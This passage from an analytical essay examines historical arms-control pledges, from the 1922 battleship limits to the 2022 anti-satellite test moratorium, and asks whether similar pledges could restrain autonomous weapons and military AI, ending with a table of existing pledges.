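| Blinding lasers, 1995 | All parties | Use and transfer | Injuries on the battlefield | States have generally kept it |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | United States, then 37 others | Destructive missile tests | Tracking the debris | Russia, China and India stayed out |

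### Battleships, 1922 and 1930

The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of the great powers' large warships. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the United States and Britain imposed unequal limits on Japan, in a ratio of ten to six, and sought their own advantage as well as stability.

The treaties did not provide for inspections, which Coe and Vaynman argue were unnecessary. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and reporters could see it. The British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts", although it accepted that spies would miss small excesses in tonnage. Japan cheated, but the limits held down competition in large warships until the mid-1930s. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later.

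For over a decade the powers spent less on large warships, but they kept building other arms. The effect on the danger of war is harder to establish. The 1922 treaty also limited fortified bases in the Pacific, which should have made it harder to attack across the ocean. Suppose an attacking fleet needs one and a half times the defender's strength. An American fleet of 10 could defeat a Japanese fleet of 6 if it arrived intact. If it lost a fifth of its strength because it had no secure base nearby, it would arrive with 8, less than the 9 it needed. Japan's 6 could not defeat 10 in American waters either, so each country should have felt safer at home. The treaty did less to protect places in between, such as the Philippines.

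*The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the historical evidence as ambiguous and scholars as deeply divided over whether arms limits have made the world safer. The talks between the world wars did not prevent the Second World War, and the superpowers later avoided fighting each other while heavily armed. Supporters of disarmament reply that the earlier agreements never went far enough. These cases don't isolate the effect of a treaty, because so much else differed between the two periods.

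### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

In the autumn of 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban, each on the condition that the other did the same. They could not agree on how to check for underground tests. According to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023), the Soviet Union resisted inspections because it feared spies would expose its exaggerated claims about its weapons. This is another example of the trade-off between transparency and security.

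The halt in nuclear testing ended during the Berlin crisis. On 31 August 1961, 18 days after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so the next day. In October it set off a bomb of about 50 megatons. President Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", as quoted in Real Time 1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*.

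The United States responded with a small underground test on 15 September but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. Because the Soviet Union kept its preparations secret until the first explosion, its lead lasted as long as the Americans took to respond, which was more than seven months for atmospheric tests.

The halt had not stopped development either. Time's *The Atom* reported that American laboratories had developed some 30 weapons with nuclear capability during it, and that scientists were eager to test them. The National Security Archive (2003), a Washington research institute, attributes the end of the halt to pressure for testing on both sides. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not the underground tests that had caused the dispute over inspections.

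The breach also made later promises harder to believe. When Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests in August 1985, American officials remembered 1961 and, as the diplomat Jack Matlock recalled, were determined "never to be taken in again". Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for UNIDIR, also point out that by then the Soviet Union had largely finished modernizing its nuclear forces, while the United States was in the middle of doing so. President Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests". Gorbachev kept his promise for 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

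Gorbachev announced another halt in October 1991, when relations were much better. This time it helped prompt an American law stopping tests for a year, and the United States has not resumed them in the 34 years since. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has still not come into force. Anews' *UN chief says nuclear tests shatter trust, wants global test ban* (2026) lists nine countries that must ratify the treaty first, including the United States, Russia and China.

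### Anti-satellite tests, 2022

In November 2021 Russia used a ground-launched missile to destroy one of its own old satellites. Five months later the United States promised "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent" tests of anti-satellite missiles (quoted in Kimball, 2022, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*). The promise was unilateral and easy to check, because a destroyed satellite leaves debris that other countries can track. The Russian test created more than 1,500 trackable pieces. Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* describes the change of approach behind the pledge, in which the United States and its allies stopped arguing over which objects in space count as weapons and began asking which behaviour is responsible.

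Canada made the same promise a month later, and five more countries followed by the end of October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). The total has since reached 37, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. But none of the 37 had carried out such a test, and Russia, China and India, which had, did not join. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the ban in December 2022, Russia and China voted against it and India abstained.

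The United States gave up little by making the pledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) observed that its wording does not rule out developing anti-satellite weapons, and that the United States had not announced any plan since the Cold War to field a purpose-built one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* explains that the United States could do without the tests because a satellite follows a predictable path, so a country that can intercept missiles can usually hit a satellite in low orbit too. The United States did so in 2008 with a missile-defence interceptor.

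Rivals have kept developing other ways to attack satellites. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* covers work in 13 countries and mentions reports of a new Chinese interceptor. In late October 2026 China tested a weapon in orbit, apparently without creating dangerous debris, according to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*. The month before, the United States had acknowledged for the first time that it had weapons in orbit, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says China Tested Space Weapon in Low-Earth Orbit*. The American pledge covers neither such a test nor weapons in orbit.

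The pledge probably has little effect on crises. A government that loses the satellites that warn it of nuclear attack might be tempted to launch first, but most of those satellites spend most of their time about 36,000 kilometres up, beyond the reach of nearly all existing interceptors. The pledge mainly prevents debris, which endangers everyone's satellites, including those of the country that fires.

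### Biological weapons, 1969 and 1972

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. He said the United States would do only defensive research and dispose of its stocks. It began destroying them in July 1971, with wide publicity, and the Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit a converted facility.

Soviet diplomats had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. Bidgood and Revill cite an American cable from August 1970, less than nine months after Nixon's announcement, that reported signs of a change in the Soviet position. By the end of March 1971 the Soviet Union had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and in August the two governments published identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention, which they signed in 1972, banned developing, producing and stockpiling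 the weapons but provided for no routine inspections. A 1925 protocol already banned using them in war.

So a one-sided pledge helped produce a mutual ban in under three years. But the Soviet Union then secretly enlarged its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's main drafters, had violated it for about two decades before Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted this in 1992.

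This history does not directly show that Nixon's pledge was a mistake, or that inspections would have saved the convention. The American effort to prove compliance was unusually open, yet a senior Russian scholar later said that the Soviet military would not have believed it "regardless of what the US did". This recollection deserves some caution because it conveniently excuses the Soviet programme. But the difficulty is real, because showing a rival an empty laboratory proves nothing about the laboratories the rival has not seen. Soviet officers who believed that the Americans were cheating would have thought it foolish to stop their own programme.

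Inspectors would have faced the same problem. Defensive research uses many of the same germs and much of the same equipment as weapons research, so they would have had to judge a laboratory's purpose as well as its contents. More access would have raised the chance of catching a programme that size, though perhaps not a small one.

Bidgood and Revill connect Nixon's pledge with arms-control diplomacy, not with the outcome of any crisis. They suggest that the superpowers used the talks on biological weapons as a step towards more important talks on nuclear missiles and missile defences. If so, the pledge may have indirectly helped strategic stability, even though one side broke the resulting convention.

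### Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which were built for use on or near a battlefield, and remove others from its ships and attack submarines. He also took American bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. He would do this whatever the Soviet Union did, but invited it to follow. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. Bush made a second set of promises on 28 January 1992, and Yeltsin replied the next day. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Yeltsin also promised to stop developing sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles.

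Corin points out in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that these promises were not legally binding and that neither side could verify them. The United States also implicitly kept the right to put the weapons back on its ships in a crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Even so, the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, faster than in any other period, according to Koch (2018) in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*.

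Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing in 1985 had brought no American halt in 19 months, but in 1991 he answered Bush's announcement of weapons cuts in eight days. By then the two governments trusted each other much more, and both had largely finished modernizing their forces. The Soviet Union also needed the money, and a Soviet official estimated that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. Gorbachev had written to Reagan only a day before announcing the test halt, whereas Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before announcing the cuts on television. Because all these things changed together, Bidgood and Revill cannot tell which mattered most.

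The order to stand down the bombers was the most directly relevant to the danger of a crisis. By the end of the day their crews stood down, the United States had no bombers on alert for the first time in over 30 years, according to a 2012 book by Koch with the same title. Bombers on alert can take off before enemy missiles arrive, so taking them off alert made them easier to destroy on the ground. But it also made the United States look less like it was preparing to attack. Washington could accept the risk because its missile submarines would survive an attack.

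However, the order came when neither side expected a war. Good relations made the pledges possible, and no confrontation on the scale of the Cuban crisis tested whether they would restrain anyone. The pledges also depended on relations staying good. By 1996 Russian officials were discussing whether to reverse the 1991 pledges in response to NATO expansion.

### Development, testing and use

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids its members to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently, but it does not forbid developing them. It has no inspections, but blinded soldiers would be evidence of a breach, and states have generally respected it. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, counts it as a preventive ban. The protocol could hardly have changed the risk of a surprise attack, though, because a weapon that blinds individual soldiers cannot disarm a country.

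In these six cases, promises about use have lasted best. Even the Soviet Union, which secretly broke the biological convention's ban on development, is not known to have used biological weapons in a war after signing it. That convention was the only one of the six to forbid developing an entire class of weapon. Promises about testing failed in 1961, when both superpowers wanted to test. The United States has kept its promise not to test since 1992, but by then it had tested for more than 45 years.

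Promises about using a weapon are easy to keep partly because they let a country hold on to the weapon, which is also why they do little to reassure a frightened rival. A promise not to develop a weapon would reassure the rival much more if the rival could believe it, but the Soviet biological programme shows how hard it is to make such a promise believable.

### The weapons states choose to give up

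States tend to renounce the weapons they value least. Nixon's scientific advisers told him that biological weapons were slow, unreliable and of little use on the battlefield, and the National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great". He kept chemical weapons, which the council did value. In 1991 people in the US Navy already wanted to remove nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser privately called one of the missiles Bush cancelled "a terrible program". In 2022 the United States gave up destructive anti-satellite missile tests, which it did not need.

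This creates a selection problem, because the pledges governments have made are not a fair sample of the ones they might make. Suppose governments keep 90 per cent of their pledges about weapons they hardly want and 30 per cent of their pledges about weapons they want badly. If nine in ten pledges concern weapons they hardly want, they will keep 84 per cent overall. Anyone who used that figure to predict whether governments would keep a pledge about a weapon they want badly would overestimate the chance by 54 percentage points.

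Governments can also value the same weapon differently. The US Army's tests had suggested that a large biological attack would work, but the United States had nuclear weapons that it trusted more. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too and evidently still wanted biological ones. The side that wants a weapon more is therefore more likely to break a mutual pledge, and it has good reason to hide how much it wants the weapon.

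Bidgood and Revill suggest that one-sided pledges are more likely to succeed once a weapon's development or production has levelled off. They doubt that nuclear pledges would do well at present because the nuclear powers are modernizing their forces. Autonomous weapons are at an even less promising stage for a pledge because armies in Ukraine and elsewhere are rushing to improve them.

### Weapons that states still want

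Battleships are the main exception to the selection problem. They were the core of naval power in 1922, yet the treaty limiting them lasted more than a decade. Rivals could see them being built and had years to respond. The superpowers' halt on nuclear testing collapsed in 1961, after less than three years, when both wanted to test. The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons, could hide them, and cheated on the treaty banning them. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit Coe and Vaynman's model, in which an agreement without inspections lasts if the risk of detection outweighs the gain from cheating.

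Autonomous weapons resemble biological weapons more than battleships, because a forbidden drone can look exactly like a permitted one, much as a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory. But an army would have to train ordinary units to fight alongside its swarms, so more people would know about the swarms than knew about the Soviet germ programme. The temptation to break a pledge would also be greater, because a swarm could help win a battle within minutes, while a disease takes days to act and may spread to the attacker's own troops. Sauer argues that autonomous weapons matter more to armies than blinding lasers do, so the success of the 1995 laser ban is only a limited guide to whether a ban on autonomous weapons would work.

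A pledge that eventually fails may still delay an arms race. Dmitry Stefanovich, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, argues that Russia's 2019 promise not to deploy certain missiles slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat before the promise ended. In the same annex, Rabia Akhtar argues from the experience of India and Pakistan that one-sided steps can make a tense period more predictable and signal that a state does not want to escalate. This argument is the closest the study comes to a claim about crises, but it is Akhtar's judgement, not a measured effect.

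Historians could test such claims by finding a crisis in which leaders considered attacking first and checking whether a pledge changed what they expected the other side to do. The Berlin crisis of 1961 is a promising case because the nuclear test halt was in force when the crisis began and the Soviet Union broke it before the crisis ended. However, the halt left both arsenals in place, so its effect might differ greatly from that of a pledge that kept swarms out of both armies.

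The harm from being deceived is easier to judge. The Soviet Union cheated on its biological weapons pledge, but the United States was not defenceless because it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power that gave up swarms would have the same protection against a rival's cheating, at least for its own territory. A small country that relies on drones to hold off a larger army would lack that protection, and might discover the cheating only when the attack began.

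## Why restraint works differently for a general-purpose technology

A treaty can name battleships, test explosions or anti-satellite missiles, and rivals can look for them. Autonomous drones are weapons too, but their autonomy comes from software similar to the kind that sorts parcels and steers cars. A pledge not to develop autonomous weapons restricts one application of AI, while firms and laboratories that have made no pledge keep improving the underlying technology. This affects how quickly a state could break the pledge, what the state gives up by making it, who has to keep it, and which dangers remain even if everyone does.

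### Electricity, death rays and radar

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses a three-part definition of a general-purpose technology from economists. Such a technology keeps improving, finds a wide variety of uses in many industries, and delivers its full benefit only when other technologies and working methods change to suit it. Electricity is an example. Factories gained little by replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Screws do not qualify, because every industry uses them but only to fasten things.

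*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) groups AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine rather than with missiles, submarines or tanks. One of its examples is image recognition, which people use to label holiday photographs and the US military's Project Maven uses to analyse drone video.

Ding and Dafoe find that electricity changed warfare broadly, indirectly and late. Armed forces used it for searchlights, for firing guns, and for the telegraph and radio. It also transformed the factories that supplied them. Britain had 154 aircraft when the First World War began, and by the end its factories were making 30,000 a year. But the US Navy took about 15 years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Radar, perhaps the most important military use of electricity, came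 half a century after the physics it relied on.

Few people foresaw how electricity would be used in war. Magazine writers around 1900 expected electric rays that would destroy armies. In the 1930s the British Air Ministry, worried by rumours of a German death ray, consulted the physicist Robert Watson-Watt. He thought a death ray unlikely and was working instead on detecting objects by radio. A treaty against electric rays would have banned a weapon nobody could build without restricting radar.

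Ding and Dafoe think people who write about military AI focus too much on autonomous weapons, much as people once focused too much on death rays. The comparison is a little unfair, because drones that choose their own targets are much closer to reality than death rays were. But Ding and Dafoe expect AI to matter more in intelligence, communications, logistics and manufacturing, so even a useful pledge on one application can leave out most of the technology's effects on the military balance.

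### Telling military from civilian use

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some and not others. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman, who had worked with Coe on the model of secret arming, and Tristan Volpe proposed that two properties of a technology explain the difference.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how engineers develop it, where its owners deploy it and how quickly they could convert it. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. If military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, a rival needs closer monitoring to be sure nobody is cheating. If the technology is everywhere, close monitoring reveals more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Either condition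 makes it harder to allow enough transparency to verify an agreement without harming security.

Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed category over time, so there are 29 episodes:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for agreement | 16 episodes, including warships and combat aircraft. Agreement possible with little or no inspection |
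| Hard to tell apart | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreement possible, usually with close inspection or a narrow ban | 5 episodes: drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The "dead zone" |

A state can accept inspectors when a technology has few uses, as nuclear technology does. Reactors and enrichment plants can be used to produce electricity or bombs, so outsiders have to look inside them. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their reactors, but not that the inspectors would learn much about the army. The officials also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

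Long-range missiles became easier to limit as they grew more distinct from space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the missiles, but the Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from the same sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could tell them apart, and the two governments agreed limits without inspectors. The way states deploy a technology can therefore make it easier to limit, even if nobody intended that.

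The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated. But five episodes is a small sample, and Vaynman and Volpe graded the technologies themselves. Motor vehicles are also probably a weak test, since governments had little reason to want trucks banned. The theory holds other causes constant, but in practice rivals often disagree for reasons unrelated to technology.

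### Why the anti-satellite talks failed

In Vaynman and Volpe's main example, both superpowers could see the advantage of restraint. In the 1960s satellites did a few recognisable jobs, and American officials were confident that they could spot a Soviet bomb in orbit, so the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit did not include inspections. During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock with one another, and a craft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage it. Armies had begun to rely on satellites for targeting and navigation, and businesses had begun to rely on them for shipping and surveying.

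The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first round, the Soviets repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans said they would never use it as one but struggled to find a way to prove it. They also feared that the Soviets could hide weapons on ordinary satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because spacecraft built for other missions could attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought they would reveal too much about American forces and commercial satellites. In the last round, American officials stressed the importance of inspections but were still unwilling to risk revealing that information.

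Bad relations between the superpowers surely contributed to the failure of the anti-satellite talks, but the difference between the technologies probably mattered too. The same governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979, while the anti-satellite talks were stuck. In 1987 they agreed to intrusive inspections of intermediate-range missiles and still could not agree on satellites. The difference between the technologies may also explain why the American pledge of 2022 covered only destructive anti-satellite missile tests, which leave debris that anyone can track.

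### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only make other weapons work better, so AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied. They thought including them would have unfairly favored their theory, since governments have had little reason to seek limits on them. Their expectation that AI belongs in the dead zone is therefore an extrapolation, though later work supports it.

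Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applies the theory to foundation models, large models trained on vast amounts of data and then adapted to many tasks. He looks for a point at which an outsider could tell military from civilian work. The data, algorithms and computing power that go into a model are useful for both, and so are the finished model's abilities. A model that helps doctors diagnose patients could also help medics sort casualties on a battlefield. Fine-tuning a model for a delivery company is much like fine-tuning one for military supply. An outsider could learn a little more from the rules on who may use a model and from how long it takes to convert a civilian model to military use.

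Hickey considers computing power the most promising place to look, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. But inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a prohibited computation, unlike highly enriched uranium, leaves no physical trace to distinguish it from a permitted one. Small drones are also hard to monitor, because many military ones look just like civilian ones.

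### Breakout starts from a higher base

A shipyard that stops building battleships loses the workers who know how to build them, but an army that stops developing autonomous weapons loses much less, because civilian engineers go on improving the software that recognises objects and navigates without a satellite signal. Hickey notes that a military would still have to fit a civilian model to its hardware, test it and make it work with other systems. This work takes time, but much less than starting from nothing.

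Under Coe and Vaynman's condition for a lasting deal, civilian progress could break a deal by making secret arming more likely to succeed. In the earlier example, the deal held when one round of secret arming had a 0.1 chance of success but broke when that chance doubled to 0.2. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even chance is about 0.15. To save the deal at 0.2, the watching state would have to raise its chance of detection from 0.3 to about 0.43, for a technology that is unusually hard to watch.

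But the other figures would probably change too. If the cheat can convert civilian technology quickly, so can a victim with a similar civilian industry, which makes a secret lead shorter and less valuable. If this halves the gain from being newly armed, from 6 to 3, the temptation falls from 1.04 to 0.47, below the penalty of 0.84, and the deal holds. Fast breakout is therefore most dangerous between unequal rivals, because a country with few AI engineers and no drone factories could not catch up quickly even if it noticed the cheating early.

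### Restraint can reach into the economy

A promise not to field autonomous weapons places no direct burden on civilians, but proving that the promise is being kept does, because a rival that cannot tell a military drone factory from a civilian one will want to see both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how governments could inspect military production sites, or monitor the production and distribution of robots through private financial data and occasional visits. It estimates that military inspections would take two to four years to prepare, with political will and the loss of privacy as the largest barriers.

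The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have states gather AI chips into monitored facilities. It covers much more than weapons, but it shows how far limits on the underlying technology might have to reach. The United States imposed similar burdens on private industry in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and chemical firms had pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. Limits on AI could meet opposition from many more industries, because AI is spreading through nearly all of them.

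An economic cost also makes a pledge harder to sustain. With the example's original figures, the deal saved the two states a total of 2. If monitoring cost them a combined 0.05 a round, a twentieth of what they were dividing, the cost would total 1 over time at the same discount rate. That would halve the saving and cut the penalty from 0.70 to 0.35, below the temptation of 0.47, so the deal would fail. It could survive a cost of up to about 0.03 a round. Checking a pledge only by watching test ranges and battlefields would cost almost nothing, but it would also catch fewer cheats.

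### Companies and latecomers

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. Fujimoto and Benz relay a warning from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that these companies may give less weight to national interests. AI companies also make progress in months, so a treaty that takes years to negotiate may cover technology that is already obsolete.

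A country's companies can make its government's promises less credible. In 2017 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the world's best players of the board game Go. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival who thinks this way would not be reassured if the Pentagon stopped working on autonomous weapons while American companies kept demonstrating better drone software.

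How many states must join a pledge depends on how AI spreads. Horowitz described two possibilities in 2018. If armies can adapt civilian algorithms, military AI will spread quickly and early leaders will not keep their advantage for long. If the most important uses come from defence research, or need more computing power than most countries can afford, a few countries will widen their lead.

Ding and Dafoe doubt that a general-purpose technology spreads evenly, even when anyone can buy it. Before the First World War, Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines, and the best of them matched foreign ones. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and few skilled electricians. A small group of specialists could run submarines, but using radio across a whole army required many electricians throughout the country. In 1914 the Germans could read detailed Russian orders sent by radio, and they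 captured about 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

These accounts have opposite implications for a pledge. If autonomous weapons spread easily, a state that cheats gains little lasting advantage, but many states have to keep the pledge. If each signatory has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, two will both keep it 90 per cent of the time, but 20 will all keep it only 36 per cent of the time. If autonomous weapons instead depend on a strong industrial base, an agreement among a few powers would cover most of the danger. But the weaker of them would know that it might never catch up with a partner that broke its word, and the stronger would have less reason to sign.

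### What the pledge leaves untouched

Electricity endangered submarines more through radio than through electrical weapons. Ding and Dafoe quote an assessment that radio intelligence was the most important single factor in defeating German submarines in the First World War. AI could similarly endanger missile submarines and mobile launchers, mainly by helping to find them. A pledge not to develop autonomous weapons would not restrict that use.

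In the earlier missile example, the force each side needed for deterrence rose from 80 missiles to 400 when each missile could destroy 0.9 of an enemy missile instead of 0.5. Suppose AI causes the whole 0.4 increase, with 0.3 coming from software that finds targets and 0.1 from missiles that steer themselves to them. A pledge that removed only the self-steering would leave each side needing 200 missiles. If the shares were reversed, the same pledge would leave each side needing 100, close to the original 80. The accounts of how militaries hunt launchers and submarines suggest that finding the target is the harder part.

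Pledges not to develop autonomous weapons would also leave out command systems. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American strategy that uses AI to combine data from all the armed services and speed up commanders' decisions. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to connect nuclear command and control to the same system. A state could build such a system while keeping every promise about autonomous weapons, and still make its rival fear that it would decide and strike faster.

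### Gradual gains and preventive war

Only some features of a general-purpose technology make war more likely. A state has a motive for preventive war when it expects to lose strength faster than its rival can compensate it for the loss. Patell and Guest cite Robert Powell's model of this problem, in which a large shift in power can lead rivals to fight even if both have complete information.

Suppose two equally strong states are dividing something with a total future value of 20, and each would lose 1 by going to war. Fighting now is worth 9 to each of them, which is half the prize minus the loss from war. One state expects its rival to make a breakthrough by next year, after which it would win only a fifth of the prize in a war. If it waits, the most the rival can give it this year is all of this year's value, which is 1. From next year it can expect at most 5, which is its fifth of the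 prize plus the 1 that the rival would give up to avoid a war. If future value is discounted by 5% a year, waiting is worth at most 5.75, so the state attacks. If its share fell by only one percentage point a year, waiting could be worth as much as 11.26, and the two could reach a bargain. On these figures, they could still reach one if the share fell by up to about 13 points in a year.

Ding and Dafoe's account of electricity suggests that AI will shift power slowly. They estimated in 2021 that if AI followed the same timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That timetable now looks too slow, at least for drones. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, reports that Russia and Ukraine went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Ding and Dafoe also mention evidence that newer general-purpose technologies take effect sooner.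 Still, a large army has to retrain people and reorganise units before software makes much difference, and a rival can see some of that happening.

A pledge could turn these gradual gains into a sudden one. Suppose each year of civilian progress adds two points to the advantage a state would get from being the only one with swarms. Without a pledge, both sides could build swarms as the technology improves, and neither would pull far ahead. If both hold back for seven years, the first to break the pledge could gain 14 points at once, more than the bargain can offset. The risk grows as the unused technology improves, so a pledge on a fast-improving technology needs more frequent checks as the pledge gets older. Two states that could both turn civilian technology into weapons quickly would face less of this danger, because neither could keep its lead for long.

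### Pledges to stop advanced AI

Some people would restrain the technology itself by halting work on superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that a treaty on AI in general would fail for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. But they argue that a superintelligence project would fall outside the dead zone, because its enormous data centres would make it easy to recognise and nothing in the economy would depend on it until it succeeded. They would deal with autonomous drones under a separate agreement.

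They also argue that imperfect verification could be enough, because a race would be so dangerous that each state would rather hold back if the other did. In their illustrative game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice for any state that thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same.

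Autonomous weapons probably fit this game less well, because a state that built them alone might gain a lot without endangering itself. If building them alone were worth 9, each side would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would make holding back the better choice.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also find that self-interest can lead states to stop. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of a disaster that harms both sides. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or the disaster would be worse. For example, suppose two states are equal, a state that races beats one that pauses nine times in ten, and a safe victory is worth 1. If the loser gets nothing, racing is the better choice unless the harm from a disaster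 would be about 2. If the loser still gets 0.5, racing stops being the better choice once that harm would be about 0.5.

This favours a pledge on autonomous weapons if military AI spreads quickly, because losing the race would then matter less. But the shared disaster is also smaller, since a faulty swarm mostly harms the people near it unless it starts a war between nuclear powers. Under this model, governments that think such a war unlikely have little reason to hold back.

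Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is less confident that outsiders could monitor even the largest projects. One cluster of chips may serve commercial research, intelligence analysis and military work, so records that prove compliance may also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise. Better AI would help monitors detect cheating but also extract secrets from the same records, which gives the monitored state a reason to release less. Developers also learn to get more from the same amount of computing, so a permitted project might eventually produce what the treaty was meant to prevent. If monitors discover a forbidden model only after its makers have trained and copied it, the discovery comes too late.

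A halt to the largest AI training runs would do little about drone swarms. Software that recognises a tank has to be small enough to run on a drone, and armies could go on improving it with modest computers.

### Could a ban target the use instead?

Supporters of a ban can reply that states need not control a technology to forbid one use of it, as they did with blinding lasers. The 1925 ban on chemical and biological warfare likewise covered use in battle, the part other states were most likely to see. Vaynman and Volpe similarly think that, with AI, states would do better to manage behaviour than to limit what others possess. The drawback is that states can then respond to a violation only after it has done damage.

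This approach suits autonomy poorly because autonomy concerns how an attack came about, not what it did. A soldier's injuries can reveal the use of a blinding laser, but a burnt-out truck looks the same whether a pilot or software selected it as a target. The sealed records that Gubrud and Altmann propose would only partly solve this problem.

Hickey suggests restricting particular weapon platforms, modelled on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or conventional, so inspectors did not have to judge what their owners intended. The inspections also ended after a fixed period, which limited what each side could learn about the other's bases.

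A similar treaty could limit large uncrewed combat aircraft, such as successors to Taranis or the X-47B, whether or not they could choose their own targets. These aircraft need runways or carriers, and inspectors could count them much as they counted combat aircraft under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. This new treaty would not cover small drones like those Ukraine used against the Russian bombers.

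## What has become of pledges on autonomous weapons so far

No major military power has promised not to build autonomous weapons. The treaty process among governments is unfinished, China has offered to give up one kind of use, and an American directive regulates the weapons without prohibiting them. Researchers and companies have promised more than any major military power, but they don't command armed forces.

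| | Whom it binds | Rival's response | Other suppliers | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva mandate, 2026 | Nobody yet | No new restraint | Does not apply | Runs to 2028 |
| China's offer, 2018 | Nobody, since it was only a proposal | No government took it up | Does not apply | China still abstains on treaty talks |
| US directive, 2012 | The Pentagon, which may still build the weapons | No known reply | The CIA is exempt | Outlasted three changes of president, but faces revision |
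| Researchers' pledge, 2018 | Its signers, with no big arms maker among them | No known reply | Many | Still open, with no enforcement |
| Google's promise, 2018 | One capable company | No known reply | Palantir and others | Dropped in 2025 |
| Robot makers' pledge, 2022 | Six firms, one of them Chinese | A Chinese firm signed | Other makers, and buyers who add guns | Still stands, but buyers can defeat it |
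| Anthropic's refusal, 2026 | One capable company | No known reply | OpenAI and xAI | Survived the Pentagon's deadline |

### What the Geneva conference decided

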